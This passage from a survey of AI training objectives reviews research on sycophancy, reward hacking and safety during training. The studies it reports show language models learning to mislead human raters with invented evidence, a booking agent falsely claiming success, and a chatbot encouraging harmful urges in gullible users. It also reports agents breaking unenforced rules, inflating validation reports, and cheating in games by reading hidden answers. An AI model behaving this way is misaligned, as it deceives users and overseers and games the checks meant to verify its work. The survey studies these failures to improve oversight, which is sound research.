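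By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to the release process and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when user trials look good.

*Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025) suggests why users' ratings can miss this kind of harm. In its experiment, 24 students new to machine learning each debugged two faulty programs, using a different chatbot for each. One chatbot endorsed the students' misconceptions and the other corrected them. The students did significantly worse with the endorsing chatbot but rated the two as equally helpful and reliable, and 71% noticed no difference. The group was small, but each student used both chatbots, so the equal ratings did not come from comparing different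 people.

### When optimisation raises agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training against a learned score makes a model agree more often with false beliefs. Take a prompt that contains a false belief, and let $p$ be the share of the starting policy's replies that agree with it. As in the earlier analysis of KL penalties, training multiplies the probability of a reply with score $s$ by $e^{s/\beta}$ and then rescales. Let $m_1$ be the average of $e^{s/\beta}$ over the agreeing replies and $m_0$ its average over the correcting ones. The share of agreeing replies after training is

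$$q = \frac{p\,m_1}{p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0}$$

and subtracting $p$ gives

$$q - p = \frac{p(1-p)(m_1 - m_0)}{p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0}$$

Agreement therefore rises exactly when $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$. When optimisation is weak, $e^{s/\beta}$ is close to $1 + s/\beta$, and the condition is that agreeing replies have the higher average score. Suppose 20% of replies agree and score 0.7, and the other 80% correct the user and score 0.5. At $\beta = 0.2$, agreement doubles to 40%. Because of the factor $p(1-p)$, a model that initially almost never agrees with the false belief will change little unless the score gap or the optimisation is extreme.

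Under strong optimisation, a few very high scores can reverse the result, as in the cupboard example when half of the near-misses were overrated. Agreement can then rise even though corrections score higher on average.

Shapira and colleagues trace the gap in scores back to the people who compare replies. The comparisons that matter are those between an agreeing reply and a correcting one. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds that people prefer one reply to another equal the difference between the two scores. Averaging over these mixed pairs gives

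$$\text{average score of agreeing} - \text{average score of correcting} = \mathbb{E}\left[\ln\frac{P}{1-P}\right]$$

where $P$ is the probability that people prefer the agreeing reply. If the right-hand side is positive, weak optimisation raises agreement. This is not quite the same as people preferring agreement most of the time. Suppose they choose the agreeing reply 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth pair, where the falsehood is glaring. They choose agreement in 54% of comparisons overall, yet the average log-odds are about -0.09, because strong preferences count for more than mild ones.

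The derivation assumes unlimited data, so collecting more comparisons from the same people would only reproduce their bias more exactly. With unlimited data, a predictor fitted to ratings by squared error outputs the average rating, and the gap is whatever extra credit people give for agreement.

People might give this credit out of politeness, or because they hold the same false belief. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that the bias is worst when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the reply, as with ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons.

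They measured the gap between the scores that publicly available reward models gave to agreeing and correcting replies, using 64 of each for every factual question in a set where each question had a wrong belief added. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on 30% to 40% of the prompts. As $n$ grew, best-of-$n$ made sycophancy more common on those prompts but less common on the remaining majority.

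Their proposed correction subtracts a penalty from the score of every reply that agrees with a false belief:

$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\ \beta \ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

In the example with scores of 0.7 and 0.5, the penalty is 0.2, which holds agreement at 20%. They prove that, among all policies that do not raise agreement, the resulting one is closest in KL divergence to the policy that training would have produced without the penalty. The correction requires a detector for agreement and a way to tell which beliefs are false. A policy trained against an imperfect detector may learn to agree in ways the detector misses, such as by leaving out inconvenient facts. The penalty also does not reduce the starting rate of agreement, which matters a great deal if most sycophancy is present before training on human feedback.

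### Where in training sycophancy arises

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) reported in *Don't Blame The Preferences* that it mostly is. They tested three small open models whose developers had published a version from each stage of training. Pretraining teaches a model to predict text, supervised fine-tuning teaches it to imitate example replies, and preference training teaches it to favour the replies that won comparisons.

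One test measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when a user pushed back. Another measured how often it agreed with the user's opinion when choosing between two options, so 50% is neutral. The last measured social sycophancy, such as validating a user's feelings or accepting a doubtful premise. All figures are percentages.

| Test | Model | Pretraining | Fine-tuning | Preference training | Final |
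|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushback | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| Pushback | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Pushback | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinion | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Opinion | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| Social | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| Social | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
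| Social | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised sycophancy in four of the nine cases, by an average of 4.2 points. In every case, fine-tuning had already brought sycophancy to at least 92% of its level after preference training. The largest late increase, OLMo's 11.7 points on opinions, came after preference training, in a stage that used program-checked rewards.

Yang and colleagues also measured sycophancy in the training data, using a direction in each model's internal activations that tracks it. Fine-tuning and preference data scored about the same per example, but the models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many fine-tuning examples as preference examples. Even so, the winning replies in the preference data scored higher than the losing ones for all three models, so the comparisons favoured sycophancy to some degree.

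These results fit the theory better than the two titles suggest. Shapira and colleagues explain a change during optimisation. A gap that favours agreement on some prompts and correction on others would produce the mix of small rises and falls in the table. Yang and colleagues explain where most of the starting level comes from. Two things limit what their study implies for rating predictors. The preference stage trained directly on comparisons, so no policy searched for the highest output of a separate predictor. Language models that had been through preference training also wrote much of the fine-tuning data, so human bias may have entered that way.

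The bias also varies between groups of raters. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) measured how much more often raters preferred the more agreeable of two replies to the less agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 points among crowdworkers who imagined themselves as the user, 8.6 points among visitors voting on a public website, and 1.5 points among annotators recruited in five countries to represent diverse values. It was often largest where agreement was appropriate. But when users made invalid moral claims, the website's visitors favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points, while the five-country group slightly favoured the less agreeable one.

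### Training that misled people

Two experiments from 2024, on models far weaker than today's, showed what can happen when a policy trains on feedback that people get wrong. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models of about 7 billion parameters to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. Afterwards, 35 people had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students experienced in Python had ten minutes to judge each program. They judged 250 problems per task and earned more for correct verdicts.

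The share of outputs that people approved rose by 6 to 14 percentage points after training, but the outputs were hardly more likely to be correct. The table shows how often people accepted wrong outputs.

| Task and training reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, predictor of judgements on this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, predictor of general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
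| Programs, passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained models invented more convincing evidence and made more consistent arguments for wrong answers. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed the tests people wrote for them. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so carelessness does not explain the change. When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people much less, so the flawed reward was mostly responsible. The question-answering results are the closer match to a rating predictor, because the programming reward came from a program that imitated how people test code.

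Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, a booking tool failed where the user couldn't see it, and the model learned to report that the booking had succeeded. In another, users described harmful urges to a therapy chatbot. Only 2% of users would reward the chatbot for encouraging these urges, and the messages from that 2% contained hints that they were gullible. The model learned to encourage the urges of those users and to give everyone else sensible advice.

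A perfect predictor of each user's rating would reward exactly this policy. The behaviour is hard to catch, since a random sample of 100 conversations would include only about two with such users. Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity did not distinguish the trained model from the original. Adding safety examples to the training data did little to reduce the behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the data. When another language model filtered out harmful conversations, the booking assistant stopped lying about its success but began talking users out of booking at all. Williams and colleagues used simulated users, so their results show that a model can learn to target a vulnerable minority but don't measure how common such people are.

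### How firmly people hold their preferences

People can also be unsure of their own judgements. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to choose the better of two chatbot replies and then explain each choice. Four times per person, the explanation page showed the rejected reply as the one they had chosen. People missed 91% of these 200 swaps, and some praised details found only in the reply they had rejected.

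This suggests that many choices rest on weak preferences, and that asking people for their reasons is a poor check on those choices. It does not mean that 91% of preference labels are wrong, because a normal system records the choice before anyone could swap it. The participants' choices also matched a well-known dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

To see what unreliable labels do to a predictor, Wu reversed a random share of the comparisons in that dataset. Reversing 16% of them halved the average score gap between winning and losing replies for a small reward model, and 33% did so for a larger one, while the usual accuracy measure barely moved. Some of this is harmless. If a share $f$ of labels is reversed at random, a reply that people prefer with probability $P$ wins with probability

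$$P' = (1-f)P + f(1-P)$$

With $P = 0.8$ and $f = 0.3$, this is 0.62. The score gap shrinks by about two thirds, from 1.39 to 0.49. With random mistakes, unlike shared ones, the better reply still ranks first, and more data would make that ranking more certain. But mistakes are probably most common in close comparisons, and reversing the closest 30% nearly destroyed the signal, while reversing the clearest 30% left it largely intact.

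### Giving raters more information

The simplest remedy is to let people see what they missed. An owner who opens the oven before rating will give the hidden dishes a -1, and a user who can see the booking tool's error message will not reward a false confirmation. This lowers the shared mistake $b$ directly.

Giving raters more time may not be enough on its own. In Wen and colleagues' question-answering task, the predictor was trained on judgements from people who had no time limit, and training against it still raised the acceptance of wrong answers by 24 points. But several people working without a time limit had established the correct answers, so combining careful judgements can work where single ones fail. Combining judgements for every rating costs too much, but a developer could do it for a sample, including the outputs with the highest predicted ratings.

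Choosing different raters helps when only one group of raters has the bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend using more representative groups of raters and checking that the data include enough cases in which a user needs correcting. Neither measure helps when every rater is missing the same fact.

### Rating before or after the results

Another option is to delay the rating until the outcome is known. A rating given straight after a conversation depends on what the rater expects to happen, and the agent can raise that expectation with false promises. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained shopping chatbots on two kinds of feedback, using a language model as the judge. One chatbot learned from judgements made at the end of the conversation, and the other from judgements made after a simulation had revealed whether the purchase met the customer's needs. The simulated result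 did not depend on what the chatbot had claimed about the product, so false claims could not improve it.

They then tested the chatbots on 200 people, who rated them from 1 to 5 before and after learning whether their purchase met a stated requirement. Utility was -1 for an unsuitable purchase, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for a suitable purchase at the lowest price.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback after results |
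|---|---|---|
| Rating before the result | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | -0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A developer who collected only immediate ratings would have seen no real difference between a chatbot that left its users worse off and one that helped them. This is strong evidence for delaying ratings when a result arrives soon and is easy to check. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer chains of cause and effect will need more elaborate simulations.

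Farquhar and colleagues object to using results in this way because it can bring back the multi-step exploits that MONA is meant to prevent, as it did in their loan experiment. Their advice protects against an agent that can arrange for the result to look good. If the kitchen robot also controls the camera that records the evening's results, waiting until evening gives it more time to interfere. But MONA does not address sycophancy in a single reply, which Liang and colleagues' method reduced.

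The choice therefore depends on whether the agent can more easily influence people's expectations or the evidence they see later. A shopping chatbot can easily mislead a customer about a television's resolution, but it cannot change the resolution of the one that arrives. An agent that writes its own progress reports can influence both, so its developer would need an independent record of the results. As a compromise, developers could show raters how similar decisions by other systems turned out, then have them rate the agent's new actions in advance. This should improve raters' foresight without giving the agent credit for its own results, though it could gradually regain that credit if raters learn from its past successes.

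### Helping people to evaluate

Language models can also help raters by criticising an answer, writing tests for a program, splitting a task into smaller parts or arguing against each other. Wen and colleagues point out that researchers had tested few of these methods on the subtle, misleading errors that training on human judgement encourages.

The helpers are also biased. When Wu calmly told fifteen language models that they had preferred a reply they had in fact rejected, nine of them almost always objected. But when the user pressed them to change a choice they had correctly remembered, most gave in about nine times in ten. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model against automated judges whose instructions emphasised values such as empathy and supportiveness. It agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than models trained with instructions that played those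 values down.

A developer can test an assistant the way Wen and colleagues tested people. The developer takes outputs from the trained policy whose correctness is already known, and has some people judge them with the assistant's help and others without it. Errors planted by hand are a weaker test, because the policy has learned to make the errors that people overlook. If people with the assistant's help still accept more wrong outputs after the policy is trained than before, the policy has learned to mislead them and the assistant together.

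## Accidents during training under each kind of objective

Even when its ratings are correct, an agent can do harm while it is still learning. Suppose the kitchen robot predicts a score of 0.5 for snatching a glass off the shelf, but snatching breaks the glass and scores -1. It correctly predicts 0.2 for lifting the glass slowly. If each result moves the prediction a tenth of the way towards the true score, the prediction for snatching falls to 0.35, then 0.215, then 0.09. The robot breaks three glasses before it switches to lifting them slowly, whether the -1 comes from a sensor or from its owner.

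An agent that learns from environment reward discovers a danger by running into it, and so does an agent that people rate only after it acts. Human judgement can prevent the first accident only if it comes before the agent acts. People can often see an accident coming, so they can block the action or rate a simulation of it.

### A person who blocks dangerous actions

*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) tested the first option on agents that learned three Atari games from the game score. It defined one catastrophe for each game: moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting the player's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level of Road Runner. One of the researchers watched every frame and substituted a safe action whenever the agent was about to cause a catastrophe. The agent then received a penalty in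 place of the game's reward.

This phase lasted 4.5 hours, with the game slowed down so that a person could keep up. The researchers then trained a classifier, the blocker, to imitate the person's decisions, and it was used to oversee the agent for another 12 to 24 hours at full speed. A missed catastrophe is worse than a needless block, so the blocker could start by blocking any slightly suspicious action. The researchers could then relax it until the agent was able to learn the game.

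Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. When the person and then the blocker oversaw them, the agents caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, the death rate fell 50-fold, from 5 per 1,000 frames to 1 per 10,000.

Road Runner was harder because its catastrophes were more varied and because the agent could profit from them. Dying at the right moment lets the player repeat part of the first level, where the agent earned more points than on the second. An early version of the blocker stopped the agent from doing this in the usual way, but after 16 million frames the agent learned to run along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the Coyote to kill it. The death rate rose almost to what it was without oversight. Saunders and colleagues presume that the blocker failed because this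 position looks different from the others on the screen.

They then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the labels of the 20,000 frames that the blocker had learned from. The retrained blocker cut the death rate from 2 per 1,000 frames to 1 per 10,000, so human error had caused much of the problem. But a blocker is also a learned model of human judgement, and an agent that gains from a catastrophe will find the blocker's errors just as it finds a rating predictor's. The Pong blocker did pass a test of this kind, stopping every attempt to enter the forbidden zone by an agent that had earlier learned to seek it out.

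### What blocking adds to a penalty

The experiment also included agents that received the penalty but that nobody blocked once the initial period of human oversight was over. They caused far fewer catastrophes than agents without oversight, so the human judgements were useful even as a penalty alone. But these agents never stopped causing catastrophes completely. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than anything the agent could gain in an episode, so a catastrophe was never worth the cost. (In Space Invaders, the learning algorithm limited the size of rewards, which weakened the penalty.)

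The agents kept making the mistake because they forgot how to avoid it. Once a Pong agent avoids the forbidden zone, it stops receiving the penalty, and further training can overwrite what it learned. Saunders and colleagues tested this by counting how often a trained agent attempted a catastrophe that the blocker then prevented. The agent made about 12 attempts per 1,000 episodes while it was still learning and 3 with learning off. It made none when learning was off and it always took its most probable action. With learning on, the probability of a forbidden action sometimes rose from one in a billion to 0.3. A blocker guards against these lapses because it does not change as the agent learns.

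The human labour is harder to reduce. Saunders and colleagues estimate the time a person must spend watching as

$$C = t \times \rho \times N$$

where $t$ is the time per observation, $N$ is the number of catastrophes that the blocker needs as examples, and $\rho$ is the number of observations per catastrophe. In Pong these were 0.8 seconds, 120 and 166, which gives about 4.4 hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid the zone, $\rho$ rose to about 100,000. Starting with an agent that was already this careful would have required about 110 days of continuous watching. They also estimate that it would take a person at least a year to oversee an agent in Montezuma's Revenge, where it might need 100 million frames to reach every dangerous ledge.

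The three catastrophes were also easy to stop at the last moment. By contrast, a kitchen robot that has carried a leaning stack of plates halfway across the room may have no safe action left, so a person who watches only for the final slip would intervene too late.

### Rating simulated behaviour

ReQueST (reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization) lets people rate dangerous behaviour that has never happened. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, describe a procedure with these steps:

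1. **Learn a simulator.** The developer records behaviour in the real environment and fits a model that predicts the next state from the current state and action.

2. **Generate behaviour to rate.** A search finds the simulated sequence of states and actions $\tau$ that maximises

$$J(\tau) + \lambda \ln p(\tau)$$

where $J$ measures how useful a rating would be and $p(\tau)$ is the probability that the simulator gives to the sequence. A larger $\lambda$ keeps the behaviour more realistic. The search uses four versions of $J$ in turn. They favour the highest predicted reward, which exposes overrated behaviour, the lowest predicted reward, which turns up dangers, the most disagreement within an ensemble of predictors, and the least similarity to behaviour that people have already rated.

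3. **Collect ratings.** A person labels each simulated step as good, neutral or unsafe, and each label stands for a fixed reward.

4. **Fit the predictor.** The developer trains it on the new labels and returns to step 2 until the person is satisfied with what it has learned.

5. **Act.** The agent uses the simulator to plan actions with the highest total predicted reward.

Reddy and colleagues tested this with simulated users. In a navigation task, the agent started training in one corner of a square, far from a trap, and started the test in the opposite corner, close to it. Agents that asked the users only about their own real behaviour rarely met the trap in training, so their predictors learned nothing about it, and they failed 75% of the time in the test. ReQueST's predictor classified every unsafe state correctly, and its agent never entered one. An agent can therefore have few accidents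 in training because it has not yet reached the danger, and that lack of experience makes it less safe later.

Much of this advantage came from being able to ask about any place on the map. Asking about random positions also worked but needed more ratings. The choice of questions mattered more in a car-racing game. Leaving out questions about the behaviour with the lowest predicted reward did the most damage, because the car rarely reached unsafe states unless the search targeted them.

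The navigation task provides little evidence about whether a learned simulator is good enough, because Reddy and colleagues wrote its model of movement by hand. The car-racing simulator learned from data, but the data came from exploration without a person in charge, which could cause accidents on a real road. Reddy and colleagues point out that one simulator can serve many tasks, so any accidents while collecting its data need to happen only once, and that recordings of safe human behaviour could replace the exploration.

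### Falling off a cliff in a 3D environment

Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback*, took up that suggestion and used real people throughout. Their agent sees a 3D arena in first person and has to eat three apples, one behind a gate, without falling off the edge. Twenty contractors spent a total of 160 hours exploring the arena, and the researchers trained a neural network on their recordings to predict future images.

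Contractors then watched simulated clips and, for each one, drew a curve rating the agent's performance from moment to moment on a scale from -1 to 1. This took about 10 hours. The first 500 clips showed the agent acting at random, and another 200 showed behaviour that the first predictor scored very high or very low. To act, the agent simulated 128 random plans, chose the one with the highest predicted reward, carried out its first 50 steps and planned again.

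For comparison, a standard reinforcement-learning agent received 1 point for each apple and lost 1 for each fall. Even in the best case, it fell more than 900 times before it learned to stay on the platform. Training with ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls, depending on the size of the arena. But the standard agent eventually ate all three apples, while the ReQueST agent ate two on average and an agent that moved at random ate one.

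All of ReQueST's falls in training were mistakes by the contractors as they explored. More careful contractors could bring the total close to zero, and Rahtz and colleagues say they did not try very hard to prevent these falls. When the researchers removed every unsafe recording and repeated the whole procedure, the agent was about as safe as before, so it did not need the falls to learn to be safe. However, some environments are dangerous even for careful people. For example, only a few experts could safely explore what a helicopter can do, and 160 hours of their time would be hard to find.

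Only about 10 of the 500 random clips showed the agent eating an apple. When contractors gave only good, neutral or unsafe labels, the predictor had too few good examples to learn from, and the agent barely managed to eat one apple consistently. The curves avoided this problem by rewarding the agent for getting closer to an apple, but an agent that maximised them would have stood next to the apple forever. The researchers therefore added a bonus of 100 whenever the predicted reward rose above 0.7 and soon dropped below 0.1, as it would when an apple disappeared. The agent sometimes exploited this by walking up to an apple, turning sharply away and looking back to collect the bonus again.

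The reduction in falls cannot be attributed to ratings alone, because the standard agent had neither the simulator nor the human recordings. A planner that used the same simulator with the true reward would have been a fairer comparison. Without that comparison, the experiment shows that ratings were good enough to replace the true reward in this method, but not that they made the method safer.

A second task gives stronger evidence for training on predicted ratings. In this task, the distance between two blocks determined the standard agent's reward, and touching a block counted as unsafe. The standard agent pushed the blocks apart, which kept its reward high until the end of the episode, and barely did the task. ReQueST's predictor scored images of the arena, so moving the blocks earned its agents nothing, and contractors had marked approaching the blocks as bad. Only ReQueST agents could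 do the task, although they still touched the blocks fairly often in the smaller arenas.

The method works best when people can recognise a state that is nearly unsafe. There is no such state when a robot holds a porcelain cup above a stone floor, because the situation is safe until the robot opens its gripper. Rahtz and colleagues suggest that a simulator might learn from dropped plastic cups instead, if it generalises well enough.

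### Learning only a safety cost

The scarcity of successful examples matters less if the environment already rewards the task. A developer can keep that reward and use human feedback only to learn what is unsafe. The agent then solves

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\right] \le d$$

where $r_t$ is the environment reward, $c_t$ is the learned safety cost and $d$ is the most cost that the designer will accept. A common method is to maximise $r_t - \lambda c_t$ and raise the weight $\lambda$ whenever the agent exceeds the limit.

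*Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) divides the agent's behaviour into segments and asks an evaluator to mark a segment unsafe if anything unsafe happens in it. Every moment in a segment gets that segment's label, and a classifier treats a moment as unsafe if it appears more often in unsafe segments than in safe ones. Suppose the kitchen robot wipes the counter in 40 segments and breaks a glass in 25 of them. The classifier will wrongly treat wiping as unsafe, because it appears in 25 unsafe segments and only 15 safe ones. It will correctly treat breaking a glass as unsafe, because that never appears in a safe segment. If the labels are right and cover every situation, the classifier's errors can only make the agent too cautious.

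In 7 of 11 cases on simulated tasks, the resulting policies came within 80% of the performance of the best run with the true safety cost. On one task, where a simple robot circles inside a boundary, the agent broke the safety rule in 1.9% of steps, compared with 11% and 35% for two other methods that learned from feedback and 0.4% for the best run with the true cost. A program supplied all the labels, so the results do not show how human mistakes would affect the method.

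This method requires the designer to know the limit $d$. *TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2026) removes that requirement, using only labels of whether a whole attempt, or its first part, was acceptable. Its model gives each step a factor $p_t$ between 0 and 1, and the product of these factors is the predicted probability that the attempt is still acceptable. The cost of a step is $-\ln p_t$. If three steps have factors of 1, 0.99 and 0.5, the attempt has a 49.5% chance of being acceptable, and the costs are 0, 0.01 and 0.69, so the third step accounts for nearly all of the total cost. To make at least 90% of attempts acceptable, the agent keeps its average total cost below $-\ln 0.9$, or about 0.105.

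The trained policies stayed within the hidden safety limit on all eight tasks in the paper's main table, but a simpler method with the same information exceeded it on five. A program again supplied most of the labels. In one small study, a person labelled 100 attempts per run by whether a simulated runner fell, and the method still produced fewer violations than the two alternatives. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) also learns the cost and its limit, but from preferences.

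Asking about safety separately is not always practical. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) starts from preferences that mix several unknown objectives. For example, an owner might prefer one video of the robot because it looks both faster and safer.

Learning a safety cost does not necessarily reduce accidents during training. Chirra and colleagues and Low and colleagues mainly report how safe the trained policies are. In both methods, the agent has to behave unsafely before anyone can label that behaviour. Low and colleagues used about 2,700 to 5,800 labelled attempts per task, which is harmless in a simulator but could be expensive with real glasses.

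A later agent can still benefit from these labels. Chirra and colleagues learned a cost function with a simple simulated robot, then used it, without new feedback, to train a robot that was harder to control. On the circling task, the second robot broke the safety rule in 0.18% of steps, compared with 0.63% for one trained on the true cost function, though it also earned less reward. A developer could similarly learn a cost function in simulation and then use it to train a physical robot. It would penalise known dangers from the start of training, but the robot could still cause kinds of accidents that the simulation had left out.

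### Training on physical robots

Accidents can do real damage when a robot trains outside simulation, and some recent experiments prevent them without using ratings. In *Failure-Aware RL*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) trained a real robot arm on three tasks, including pushing fragile objects without hitting a wall. Before each action, a model predicted whether the arm was likely to fail within the next few steps. If the risk was too high, a separate recovery policy chose the action instead. The model and the recovery policy were trained on demonstrations beforehand and stayed fixed while the robot practised.

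This reduced failures that needed human help by 73.1% on average and improved task performance by 11.3%. People contributed recordings of the task, failures and recoveries, but did not rate the robot's behaviour. As in Pong, a fixed safeguard prevented accidents while the agent learned from its ordinary reward. The method needs examples of failure in advance, so the researchers had to record some.

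In other robot experiments, a person takes control when the robot needs help. *UniIntervene* (2026) trained a system to handle some of these interventions on five real tasks. Human interventions fell by 57% compared with HiL-SERL, an existing method, and average success improved by 8.6%. The drop in interventions means less work for people, but it doesn't measure accidents, because people also intervene when nothing dangerous is happening.

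*Q-OIL* (2026) studied such interventions by asking eight people to supervise simulated robots. Their action was better than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections. They tended to step in when the robot's progress stalled, partly because they had been told to intervene when it was failing or making too little progress. A blocker trained on these interventions would therefore learn to recognise a stuck robot more than a dangerous one. *GAINS* (2026) reports total safety violations during training in some of its experiments, which is a more direct measure of safety.

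Frequent help can also slow learning. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) found that in some uncertain situations, letting a real robot explore alone within safety boundaries was often more effective than guiding it. This favours having people set and enforce the boundaries while the robot learns the task from its own attempts.

Constant supervision is also difficult to sustain. Liu et al. (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, name fatigue, slow reactions and cost as limits on how long and how widely people can supervise training. Software agents can act much faster than people can react. A developer can slow down a computer task, but Saunders and colleagues warn that training may then take too long. They suggest pausing only unfamiliar actions until a person has judged them. The program that decides what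 is unfamiliar would have to catch every new kind of catastrophe, because a person cannot block an action they never see.

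## Behaviour after training under each kind of objective

A robot that broke no glasses during training can still do harm every day afterwards. A robot trained on predicted ratings may hide dirty dishes in the oven because its owner never looks there, while one trained on environment reward may throw away chipped plates because its reward depends only on what remains on the counter. Which objective produces the better-behaved agent depends largely on what each leaves out, and few experiments have compared the two directly.

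### What a fair comparison needs

Suppose one developer trains a kitchen robot on its owner's predicted ratings, and another trains a robot on the number of plates it puts away. If the first robot breaks fewer plates, the objective may be the reason, but that robot may also have started with a gentler policy, worked in an easier kitchen or used a training algorithm that changed its behaviour less. To isolate the effect of the objective, both robots need the same task, starting policy and optimiser.

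The comparison also needs a measure of harm separate from both objectives. The first robot would score better on the owner's ratings even if it hid the dirty dishes in the oven, and the second would score better on the plate count even if it chipped every plate. An inspector who supplied none of the ratings and checks inside the oven would avoid these biases. The inspector should also record how much work each robot did, because a robot could avoid breaking anything by doing nothing.

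Two experiments described earlier come close to this standard, with opposite results. In CriticHack, robots trained on true completion opened the wrong drawer less often than robots trained on a learned scorer. In MONA, agents trained with approval avoided exploits that agents learned under ordinary reinforcement learning. The environment rewards probably explain the difference. CriticHack's simulator measured exactly the drawer that mattered, while MONA used rewards that an agent could earn without doing the job. MONA also shortened the agent's horizon, so its comparison changed more than the source of the reward.

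### The case for environment reward

A program gives the same score to the same behaviour every time, and flattery doesn't affect it. It can score every attempt in a long training run, including behaviour no person has rated, so training doesn't depend on a model's predictions about unfamiliar actions. These are large advantages if the program checks the right thing. For example, Wen and colleagues' question-answering models misled people much less when trained on true correctness.

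Wang and colleagues argue that program-checked rewards are less resistant to exploitation than people often assume, because the checks are narrow. A program that checks only the final answer gives full marks to both a careful derivation and a lucky guess with invented reasoning.

The checks also contain ordinary bugs. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a large training run whose developers audited the training tasks beforehand but still had to make 305 fixes across 114 code repositories during the run. One coding environment returned the names of hidden tests in its feedback. Another left the official solution in the project's version history, where the agent could look it up. Other faults included broken tasks, such as problems with no problem statement.

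A programmer can usually fix a bug like this by changing a few lines, and can then confirm that the fix works. No line of code contains a rating predictor's mistake, so the developer has to collect more ratings and hope the refitted model generalises correctly. But someone has to notice the bug first, and the Avalon developers found many of theirs only by examining what the agents did during training.

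### When the reward measures the work but omits a rule

A program can measure the work perfectly and still leave out a rule about how to do it. In *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, Shen (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter language model on simulated workflows designed to have this flaw. In one of them, the model completes jobs by computing locally or by sending requests to an outside service. Its instructions limit the number of requests, but the software does not enforce the limit. Every task can be completed within the rules, yet some violation always earns more reward than the best permitted strategy.

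Training on the task reward alone raised the share of attempts in which the model exceeded the limit from 27.1% to 75.0%. The share of the available work that it actually completed rose from 0.675 to 0.908, because the extra requests got more jobs done. The model also did more work on versions of the task that allowed the extra requests, so it had become more capable as well as less obedient. A developer who checked only the quality of the work would have seen an improvement and missed the rise in violations.

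In another workflow, the model repaired software and published a validation report, and its reward depended on the report. The reported score approached its maximum while the repairs got worse.

Shen also varied the share of training tasks that rewarded rule-breaking. After equal amounts of training, the model committed profitable violations (those that earn more than any permitted strategy could) in 18.8% of attempts when a quarter of its tasks rewarded them, and in 81.3% when all its tasks did. With further training, the model in the one-quarter condition reached 97.9%, so mixing in tasks that didn't reward violations delayed the problem but did not prevent it.

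Shen checked whether the agent followed the rules and did genuine work separately from the task reward, so these results are good evidence of what training on that reward does. They do not show that training on human ratings would have done better. A person who saw only the finished jobs would probably have rated those that broke the rules highly too, and would have needed a log of the requests to notice the violations.

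### How often finished models game their tasks

Released models also take shortcuts of this kind. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted shortcuts in 21 text games and automatically recorded whether models used them. In Wordle, for example, a file on the simulated computer contained the answer. On average, the 12 models tested used at least one planted shortcut in 17.2% of three-game sessions, ranging from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. Models exploited bugs in a game's code in 34.8% of sessions but rewrote their opponent's instructions in only 3.8%.

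Models generally cheated more when the game was harder. In a separate experiment with ten Wordle games in a row, a model that had cheated once almost always cheated again. Telling models not to cheat reduced cheating but did not eliminate it.

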